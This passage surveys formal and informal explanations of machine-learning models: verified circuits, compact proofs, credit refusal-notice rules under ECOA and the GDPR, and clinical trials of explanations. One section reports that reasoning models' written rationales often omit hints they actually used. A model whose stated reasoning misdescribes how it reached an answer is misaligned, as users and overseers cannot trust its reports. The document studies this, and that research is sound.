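The search without proofs took less than a second, but most of its circuits failed somewhere in the domain. The proved circuits were only slightly larger, though this depends on ε. The table uses ε = 0.01 for MNIST. At ε = 0.05, the average proved circuit contained 28.8 of the 31 neurons, so it simplified very little.

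Removing components one at a time can also miss smaller circuits. Suppose a network outputs a − b + c, and all three units equal the input x. Setting any one of them to zero changes the output, so the search keeps all three, even though c alone would be enough. The deletion algorithm had the same problem with δ-sufficient reasons. Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass gives a subset-minimal circuit if the guarantee also covers every combination of values the excluded components could take over the domain.

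These networks are tiny, and none is a transformer. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) proved properties of a circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. The model is one of the largest transformers with a formal explanation, but Somani first had to replace softmax with a piecewise-linear function, replace the standard activation function with a similar one, and remove the steps that rescale values between layers. These changes raised the model's prediction loss from 3.13 to 3.21. Somani then replaced attention heads in the circuit with short programs that select tokens by identity and position.

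The circuit has three connections and determines whether a quotation should end with a single or a double quotation mark. The proofs cover 1,280 fixed prompts. On all of them, the circuit chooses the same mark as a simple rule, and irrelevant changes to the prompt don't affect the choice. Each connection is necessary for some of the prompts. The choice also stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each of the values that enter the model's final step. Checking everything took 67 seconds.

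Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would have been enough to check that it follows the rule. The proof adds the most for the last property, which covers infinitely many changes, though only to internal values and not to the text. Somani also found a prompt outside the list on which the circuit fails. For a nearly identical task with brackets, the only exact circuit the search found kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

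A weaker guarantee works on the unmodified GPT-2 small. Replacing a few example prompts can change which circuit a search finds, so *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) repeats the search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keeps only the connections that nearly every search selects. With 99.9 percent confidence, the method would still keep these connections after a limited number of examples were added, removed or replaced. On a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something, the circuit shrank from 30 to 13 percent of the connections and still answered every test prompt correctly. The guarantee covers the stability of the search but not the faithfulness of the circuit, which the researchers tested only on examples.

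### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

Understanding a mechanism can also make it easier to prove something about the whole model. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests this on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no other layers. The models take four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, with an average accuracy of 99.92 percent.

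The researchers found that the models pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies its share of attention, relative to the others, by about 3.4. They used this description to write 102 kinds of proof that a model's accuracy is at least some percentage. Four of them show the trade-off:

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
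| Run the model on all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Run it only on sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the model separately, correcting for what they share | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without the correction | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because attention takes an average. For the sequence 5, 20, 63, 8, it checks sequences made from 63 (the largest number), 8 (the last number), and either 5 or 20. If the model gets all of those right, it must also get the original right. This cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

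The third proof finds the worst case for one part of the model, then for another, and adds them, which avoids checking every combination of three numbers. This loses precision when no single sequence produces both worst cases, and the test for boosted trees lost precision in the same way. The correction reduces the loss by moving the variation that two parts share into one of them before taking the worst cases.

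For proofs of the same length, the bound was generally tighter for models that matched the description more closely. A proof can therefore be used to test an interpretation, because whatever the interpretation leaves out lowers the accuracy that can be proved.

### Why small unexplained errors add up

No description of a trained network is exact. In these models, the attention scores follow one main pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next. A proof can replace the scores with this pattern, but it must assume the worst case for the remainder.

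This becomes a serious problem over several steps. Suppose each of ten layers adds an unexplained error of at most 1 and at most doubles the error it receives. In practice, the errors may largely cancel out, but a proof that doesn't show that they cancel has to allow for a total error of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023.

Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a single attention layer. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, or tables of learned numbers. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about what was left out, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the accuracy bound became useless. Another proof simplified a path that hardly affects the models' answers, the one that carries the last number directly to the output. With a standard bound on what this simplification left out, the proved accuracy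 was 0.0003 percent. A bound better suited to the problem raised it to 63 percent.

They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small in a real network. If so, a better description of the main mechanism won't be enough. They suggest reasoning about typical errors instead of the worst ones, which would give up certainty. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that both compact proofs and verified circuit discovery still work only on small models.

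### What a written rationale guarantees

A language model of any size can explain its answer in words, and this is the explanation most users see. But the model writes the explanation as it writes any other text, by predicting tokens, and nothing forces the text to match the computation behind the answer. A model that refuses applicant A a loan might cite inadequate income and a poor payment history even if the refusal depended on A's postcode.

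Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text becomes part of the model's input, so the answer can depend on it, but doesn't have to. A reader can check whether the steps are valid. If they are, and the premises are true, the conclusion is correct, but the model may have reached it in another way.

In one common test of faithfulness, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model's rationale mentions the hint in cases where the model used it. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned the hint in only 1 to 20 percent of these cases. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Young of 12 models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, whose faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. The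 paper also cites evidence that rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

A lender could still test the rationale by sampling, as with any other model. It would keep A's income and payment history fixed and vary the other facts at random. If the model refused the loan nearly every time, the two stated facts would form a δ-sufficient reason for the chosen population of applicants, regardless of why the model gave them.

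## Credit: which reasons must be given, and can they be proved?

A US lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant why. The duty dates from 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, sets out the details. Legislators wanted applicants to learn, for example, that a recent change of job had counted against them, according to the legislative history in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. Someone who knows the reason can correct an error or improve the next application. Lenders who must give reasons also find it harder to discriminate, provided the reasons are true.

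### What a refusal notice must contain

After receiving a complete application, a lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretation of Regulation B, adds these rules for lenders that use a scoring system:

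- The reasons must describe accurately the factors that the system actually scored, and may not include any others.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The CFPB's example is the age of a car.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

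The CFPB does not define "principal", but it describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, then report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Or it can use the average among all applicants for the comparison. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results. Lenders have a strong incentive to stay close to these examples because, as the Federal Reserve notes, complying with the official commentary in good faith gives them legal protection.

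A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender uses a credit score based on a credit report. The lender must then disclose the key factors that lowered the score, usually no more than four, in order of their effect. Disclosing these does not satisfy ECOA, because the factors behind the score may differ from the lender's reasons for refusing the loan.

### Guidance withdrawn, duty unchanged

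Two CFPB circulars cover how these rules apply to complex models. Circular 2022-03 affirmed that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with vague reasons. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough either.

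The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars had interpreted existing law without creating new requirements, so the statute, the regulation and the official comments still apply. One of those comments already prohibits lenders from ticking the closest item on a sample form when it isn't the factor they used. But lenders and applicants no longer have the CFPB's guidance on how specific a reason must be when a model relies on unusual data.

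In April 2026, the CFPB removed Regulation B's "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group. Opponents had objected in the National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) that the CFPB could not give one concrete example of the harms it wanted to prevent. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the new rule kept the duty to give reasons. The rule also kept the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic, the kind of discrimination that refusal notices mainly help to prevent.

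### Which reasons belong in applicant B's notice?

The small lender requires 5 points and gives 3 for adequate income, 2 for a clean payment history, 2 for low debt and 1 for long employment. The CFPB's first method requires knowing who just passes. Three of the 16 possible applicants score exactly 5: one with adequate income and a clean history, one with adequate income and low debt, and one with everything except adequate income. On average, they have 2 points for income, 1.33 each for history and debt, and 0.33 for employment. Applicant B has no points for any of the four, so these averages are also B's shortfalls.

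The table compares this method with the alternatives. The last two rows show how many of the possible explanations include each factor.

| Method | Income | History | Debt | Employment | Notice with two reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall against applicants who just pass | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 | Income, and history or debt |
| Shortfall against all 16 applicants | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Income, and history or debt |
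| Shapley value of the refusal probability | 0.193 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.026 | Income, and history or debt |
| Fewest changes that bring approval | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Income, and history or debt |
| Subset-minimal sufficient reason | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | Any of four pairs |

The first four methods agree. History and debt tie, so the lender could name both along with income and still give fewer than four reasons.

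A proof of sufficiency allows more choice, including {H, D}, which leaves out income. Because income has the largest shortfall under either of the CFPB's methods, a notice with only those two reasons would probably break the rule against leaving out a principal reason. A lender could send such a notice without meaning to mislead, since the deletion algorithm finds {H, D} most often when it tests the features in a random order.

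Listing all the sufficient reasons would show that income appears in most of them, but the number of reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features, as it did for the lender with 20 equally weighted questions. In that example, even the full list would not identify the principal reasons, because every question appears in it equally often. The CFPB's methods don't identify them either if good answers are equally common for every question, because the shortfalls all tie.

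### What a lender can prove about a notice

If a notice gives four reasons, they are often too few to guarantee the refusal. On the German credit data, the smallest sufficient reasons for boosted trees, meaning the smallest sets of feature values that guarantee the model's decision, averaged 6.3 features. Regulation B requires the principal reasons, so a lender can comply even if the reasons it gives would not guarantee the refusal.

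The two ideas coincide when a single fact leads to automatic refusal, such as a declared bankruptcy or being a minor. The lender must disclose that fact, which is a sufficient reason made up of one feature. A solver can look for such facts in a trained model by fixing each feature in turn and letting all the others vary, which takes one query per feature. However, the CFPB's examples involve explicit rules, so it is unclear whether the requirement also covers a fact that guarantees refusal only because of how a model combines its trees.

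A lender can also test whether correcting the named factors would lead to approval. This takes one run of the model once the lender has chosen the corrected values. Applicant B would pass after correcting income and history, or income and debt, but would still fail with 4 points after correcting history and debt. The misleading notice that the proof of sufficiency allowed therefore fails this test. So does {I, L}, which names employment although it is worth only one point.

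Time is unlikely to be the obstacle, since exact solvers explained many of the boosted trees discussed earlier in seconds and a lender has 30 days. But a proof about the model covers only the model's part of the decision. If an application passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. If the score is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and the officer refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment.

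### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

Finding the shortfalls is simple when each factor has its own points. In boosted trees, the effect of debt may depend on payment history, so debt has no points of its own to compare. A lender can instead use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among the factors. For a model that only adds up points, such as the small lender's, this gives exactly the shortfalls in the table.

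The result depends on which approved applicants the lender compares B with. One of the three who just pass lacks adequate income. If the lender compared B only with that person, income would contribute nothing to the difference and would no longer appear in the notice.

In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured how often such choices matter. They simulated credit records with six groups of features, trained boosted trees to predict default, and refused the riskiest 20 percent of applicants. They explained 400 refusals in each of five simulations by comparing each refused applicant with 50 who narrowly passed. With six groups, exact Shapley values take 64 runs of the model per comparison, or 3,200 per refused applicant.

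The researchers chose the 50 people in two ways: at random from everyone who had narrowly passed, and by picking those whose records followed the most similar paths through the trees. Switching from random to similar people changed the leading reason for 32 percent of refused applicants. The researchers had written the simulation, so they also knew each applicant's true risk. With the comparison group held fixed, the trained model and the true risk formula gave the same leading reason in 93.2 percent of cases, so the choice of comparison group mattered more than the model's errors.

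One applicant had recently missed payments and was using 53 percent of a $30,809 credit limit. The table shows how much each group of features contributed to the gap between this applicant's score and the scores of applicants who passed. Positive numbers count against the applicant.

| Group of features | Compared with random people who passed | Compared with similar people who passed |
|---|---|---|
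| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit, such as credit cards | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Installment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public records, such as bankruptcies | −0.13 | 0.00 |

People in the random group also used 53 percent of their credit on average, but only 54 percent of them had any late payments, so the applicant's late payments stood out. Everyone in the similar group had late payments, but they used only 27 percent of their credit, so credit use stood out instead. Sudjianto and Burakov selected this case because the change was unusually large.

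With the random group, a notice with two reasons would name late payments and the age of the credit file. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. The notice would describe the model accurately, because the researchers had deliberately made newer files less risky for people who use much of their credit. But the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against someone, so an applicant who read "length of credit history" would probably conclude that 24 years was too short.

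The 32 percent figure comes from simulated data and includes only changes in the leading reason. A notice can list up to four reasons without ranking them, so some of these applicants would receive the same list either way. The random group is closer to the CFPB's first example, which uses the average of applicants who just pass. A lender that used similar people instead would have to argue that its results were "substantially similar", which would be harder when the leading reason changes this often.

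When a lender groups features, a large contribution from the revolving-credit group doesn't show whether the problem is a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them. Scoring the three separately would require combinations that can't exist, such as a new balance with the old ratio. The lender also generally can't get the group's score by adding up the TreeSHAP scores for its individual features.

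Sudjianto and Burakov also warn against confusing a reason for refusal with evidence about risk. They measure how much a group of features adds to what the rest of the record shows about the likelihood of default. Suppose two fields record the same late payment. Each adds nothing once the other is known, so both score zero, even if the model refused the loan because of that payment. A notice based on this measure could leave out the real reason.

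### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

A lender or regulator could try to settle on a method by testing which explanations are most faithful to the model, but the tests disagree too. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2024). They analyze eight criteria themselves, including these three:

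- **Sufficiency** measures how much support for the decision remains when only the named features are kept.
- **Comprehensiveness** measures how much support disappears when the named features are removed.
- **Infidelity** measures how badly the features' scores predict the changes in the model's output when the inputs change.

For the small lender, we can "remove" a factor by giving it a satisfactory value. The notice {H, D} for applicant B passes the sufficiency test, because B is refused even with adequate income and long employment. It fails the comprehensiveness test, because correcting history and debt still doesn't bring approval. The notice {I} for applicant A passes the comprehensiveness test, because adequate income would bring approval, but fails the sufficiency test, because inadequate income alone doesn't guarantee refusal.

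Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that an explanation must be faithful but that this requirement is incomplete, because a list of features could mean "these were enough for refusal" or "the refusal depended on these", and each meaning needs a different test. They argue that the explanation's purpose must determine which meaning applies.

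They apply this idea to a procedure for refusal notices that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later sought to patent. The procedure groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and names the factors with the largest Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues see good reasons to choose a reference profile close to the approval threshold. Such a profile matches the CFPB's first example and shows applicants where they fell short. The bank's researchers allow such a choice, but their illustration uses a more favorable profile, at the 75th percentile for each feature.

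The way Shapley values divide joint effects is harder to justify. In one example, a short credit history and heavy credit use together add 4 points of risk, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries:

| Factor | Shapley value | Reduction in risk if only this factor is corrected |
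|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy credit use | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the lender refuses anyone with more than 6 points, and this applicant has 9.5. Correcting either factor named in the notice would leave at least 6.5 points, so neither correction alone would bring approval. Correcting heavy credit use, which the notice omits, would leave 5.5 points and bring approval. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

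Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the opposite weakness. If a model adds a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives neither factor any credit for it. Applicant B's refusal is similar, since no single correction would reverse it. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule. A program can compute either ranking exactly, but that doesn't settle which one identifies the "principal" reasons.

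### The same data can produce different reasons

When lenders retrain their models, the reasons they give may change even if the quality of the predictions doesn't. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models ranked accounts by risk almost equally well, scoring between 0.774 and 0.781 on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

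For each model, they ranked 79 features by the total size of their SHAP scores across the dataset. The most important features kept similar positions. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. The least important features were mostly stable too, but those in the middle moved a lot. One of them, which records whether a customer carried a balance in August 2005, had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. Agreement across all the features was still very high, at 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

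The features whose ranks changed most had average ranks between 24 and 37, so they would rarely be among the main reasons for a typical applicant. But a feature of middling overall importance may be decisive for a few people. Lin and Wang did not measure how often an individual applicant's top four reasons changed, which matters most for a refusal notice. They also split each month's payment status into several yes-or-no features. Regrouping these, as the Wells Fargo procedure would, might make the rankings more stable.

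The explanations can all be true even if the ranking is unstable, because each describes a different one of the 100 models. A lender has to report the factors scored by the model it used. But if two equally accurate models would refuse the same person for different reasons, the notice partly reflects the random seed. A proof can't remove this dependence, because it applies to one trained model.

### What European law requires

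In the European Union, the main right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's highest court interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. The case began after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed the customer's credit standing automatically and found it insufficient.

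According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

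That suggestion is close to a contrastive reason, or to a conjunctive counterfactual explanation if the company also states what else had to stay the same. A sufficient reason is less informative here because it doesn't show what change would help. The ruling also makes complicated proofs less useful to the customer. A formula with 51 inequalities, the average for the unsimplified space explanations of heart attack risk, may be correct, but it would not be much more useful to the customer than an algorithm.

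A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by citing trade secrets. If it believes the information contains a secret, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A court could therefore receive the model and check a proof that the customer never sees. It would then have access that outside auditors lack when they have only decisions and explanations.

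Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. It covers decisions that organizations make using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. A person can ask for an explanation if such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then explain the AI system's role and the "main elements of the decision taken" (wording from RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*). Article 86 does not specify a method, so those elements could be the factors that guaranteed the decision, the ones that would have changed it or the ones with the highest scores.

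The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one, and a commentary from AlgoSoc concludes that it matters only when the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. That could happen when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a model's score. The lender would then have to explain how the officer used the score, which a proof about the model can't show.

According to the text of the law, Article 86 already applies. It is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows. The amended Article 113, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, sets a general start date of August 2, 2026, and does not list Chapter IX among the exceptions. Many summaries report that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027, but for systems of this kind the amending regulation, published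 on EUR-Lex, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III.

Article 86's practical effect before December 2027 is less certain. It covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until those rules apply. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, and that legislators left its start date unchanged when they postponed the classification rules.

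## Medicine and criminal justice: when a correct explanation does not help

A lender owes a refused applicant the true reasons, whether or not they change anything. In a hospital, an explanation is worth producing only if it helps doctors make better decisions. In criminal courts, the problem is often more basic, because computing an explanation requires access to the model that people don't have. The company behind one well-known risk score, for example, keeps its formula secret.

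### Tests or explanations?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to give doctors well-founded trust in a model, show how it reaches its conclusions or expose its biases, as many people hope they will. They recommended thorough testing instead, on patients both from the hospitals that supplied the training data and from elsewhere, and warned against making explanations compulsory. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to this argument and several related ones in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

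An explanation may misdescribe the model. Noise or deliberate tampering can alter the explanation, and a simple model that stands in for a complicated one may behave differently. Cinà and colleagues accept this but argue that every technology fails in some ways and that users can learn to allow for the failures. They also advise using a simple model in the first place where possible. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) raise a similar worry about legal requirements in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. They argue that when a model is too complex to read, a duty to explain it currently means explaining it after the fact with another model. This objection does not apply to a formal explanation, because the proof is about the original network, but researchers have so far managed such proofs only for fairly small networks.

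Even a provably correct explanation may not help a doctor. A heat map on a chest X-ray shows where the network found something, but not what it found there. The network may have detected the cloudy patch that a doctor would look for, or a texture that the scanner produced. The doctor has to guess which, using intuition. Cinà and colleagues accept this objection for images, where a single pixel has no meaning, but not for health records. If an explanation names a patient's glucose level and body mass index, a clinician can judge whether those are sensible grounds for the prediction.

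Doctors may also judge explanations badly, for instance by believing those that confirm what they already thought. Cinà and colleagues compare this to the misuse of p-values, which hasn't led scientists to abandon significance testing. They recommend better training and design.

Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that testing is the more direct route. A doctor wants to know how often the model is right about patients like this one, and testing it on such patients measures that. Other critics add that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands, because trials have shown that they work. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between testing and explanation a false one, since a hospital can do both. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients doctors treat. An explanation can reveal that a model is medically implausible before anyone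 pays for a trial. Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison with drugs, pointing out that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because someone has to recognize when a machine is failing.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, also recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems. The two sides still disagree about whether an explanation helps a doctor diagnose an individual patient, and experiments can test that.

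### Explaining models that are biased on purpose

In an experiment of this kind, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

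The clinicians assessed nine patients. According to The Hospitalist, they assessed the first two without any AI, to measure their normal accuracy, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had made systematically biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw an image that highlighted the areas behind each prediction.

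| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0 percent) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations exposed the problem by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians still made far more mistakes than they had made without help. Explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so a moderate benefit remains possible. But even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were on their own.

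This is the clearest evidence that an explanation can describe a model correctly and still fail to protect a patient. However, it comes from written cases in a survey. Clinicians with a real patient might examine a strange highlight more closely, or they might have even less time to do so.

### How much does an explanation add to a prediction?

A study can credit an explanation with an improvement only if it compares the explanation with the prediction alone, because the prediction may account for the whole gain. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. One of the more reliable studies made this comparison with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller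 and colleagues, 2025) made it with skin images, and *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) made it with answers from a language model.

| Study | Type of explanation | Clinicians | Accuracy gained over the bare prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons | Saliency map | 35 | 0.8 points (not significant) |
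| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | Highlighted areas | 457 | 1.5 points |
| Chanda and colleagues | Named features of the mole, with their locations | 76 | 2.8 points |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step written reasoning | 101 | 7.2 points |

Working alone, the neurosurgeons were right 82.5 percent of the time. They were right 87.7 percent of the time with the model's prediction, and 88.5 percent when they also saw a saliency map. When the map led them to change a decision, the change was wrong in 31 percent of cases.

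Chanda and colleagues gave 76 dermatologists explanations in the terms their profession uses to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Accuracy rose from 79.9 percent with the model's prediction alone to 82.7 percent with the explanations added. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. All of them had already diagnosed the same 16 images with the prediction alone, so a second look may explain part of the gain.

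The largest effect may not come from the explanations alone. Spitzer and colleagues gave US radiologists 20 difficult cases each, with advice from GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Asking the model to reason step by step changed its answers as well as its explanations, and raised its accuracy from 75 to 80 percent. On cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect, although a separate analysis that adjusted for correctness still found a benefit. When the model was wrong, radiologists who read its reasoning followed the diagnosis about 30 percent of the time, much like those who saw only the answer. Those who received a list of five possible diagnoses followed a wrong first choice in 63 to 80 percent of cases.

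A written rationale is not guaranteed to match the model's computation, so any benefit here did not depend on a proof that it did. A radiologist can check whether the rationale fits the scan and the patient's history without knowing whether it describes how the model produced its output. For this purpose, an explanation whose medical reasoning can be checked may be more useful than one proven to match the model's computation.

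Saliency maps give a radiologist less to check, but the location they highlight is easy to compare with the radiologist's own reading. In one study in Ud Din and colleagues' review, ten radiologists rated every saliency method poorly for prostate scans, mainly because the maps put the lesion in the wrong place. A companion study found that the maps didn't help radiologists detect more lesions. Either a misplaced map misdescribes the network, or the network relied on tissue outside the lesion, and only the second is a reason to distrust the diagnosis. A provably faithful explanation would show which is the case, but this would help the developer, who can fix the network, more than a radiologist with a waiting patient.

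### Evidence from actual use

Only four of the 51 studies involved real or nearly real patient encounters, and their results differ. In one, 45 emergency department physicians received predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. A study at three other centers reported a significant improvement. In a third study, 46 clinicians at six hospitals used a system for pregnancy ultrasound and found its outlines of anatomical structures useful in 72.4 percent of cases. That figure reflects the clinicians' own opinions, and Ud Din and colleagues warn that clinicians tend to overestimate how well they understand explanations.

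Researchers found no randomized trial of explanations in clinical use for medical imaging, and studies outside imaging have the same gap. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) reports that since December 2022 Zhongshan Hospital has used a model that recommends insulin doses and explains them. But the study tested the effect of the explanations separately from this use, with eight clinicians and the records of 40 patients. In September 2026, the review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* was still calling for prospective studies that compare predictions alone with predictions plus explanations.

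Taken together, the experiments don't strongly favor either side. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review from February 2026, counted 13 studies of whether explanations improve clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found worse performance. Ud Din and colleagues found a more favorable result, with 23 of 34 studies reporting better decisions, but some of those compared an explained prediction with no AI at all. They also rated about 60 percent of the studies at high risk of bias, often because fewer than ten clinicians took part.

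The results are worst for safety, which Jabbour and colleagues studied. Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and two of them found a benefit. In another of the six, ten clinicians followed the model 86 percent of the time on cases that the researchers had chosen because the model was wrong. In a larger experiment, with 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions. The review discusses this experiment but does not count it because people had designed the explanations by hand.

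In both studies that showed a safety benefit, clinicians compared alternatives. One study presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. They had only 10 and 16 participants, but they tentatively suggest that contrastive reasons may suit doctors better than sufficient ones. A verifier's counterexamples resemble contrastive reasons, but the changes they make are usually too faint to see. In the review's largest study, people preferred counterfactual images to saliency maps. Those images came from an image generator, which can make visible changes but provides no formal guarantee.

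### What a proof about pixels leaves out

A radiologist who doubts a model is usually worried about a kind of change that a proof does not cover. For example, the model may have learned from a hospital with different scanners and patients.

Suppose a verifier has proved that 300 pixels of an X-ray are a sufficient reason for a diagnosis of pneumonia when those pixels stay fixed and every other pixel changes by at most ε = 0.01. A different scanner might make the whole image brighter by 0.03, three times the limit. Even if it brightened the image by only 0.005, the proof would not apply, because the 300 fixed pixels would change too. A new patient's X-ray would differ even more from the original, because almost every pixel would be different.

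A larger ε would cover brighter images only if the reason were empty. An empty reason would be useful evidence of robustness, but it would not explain the diagnosis or show that it was right. If a network predicts pneumonia from low bone density, a verifier could prove that the pixels showing bone are sufficient for the prediction, even though the medical reasoning is bad.

Testing on outside data directly addresses the radiologist's worry. Chanda and colleagues' model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and its accuracy on harmless moles) of 86.5 percent on images from its original source and 76.9 percent on images from elsewhere. Proofs about individual images from the original source would not have revealed that drop, no matter how many there were.

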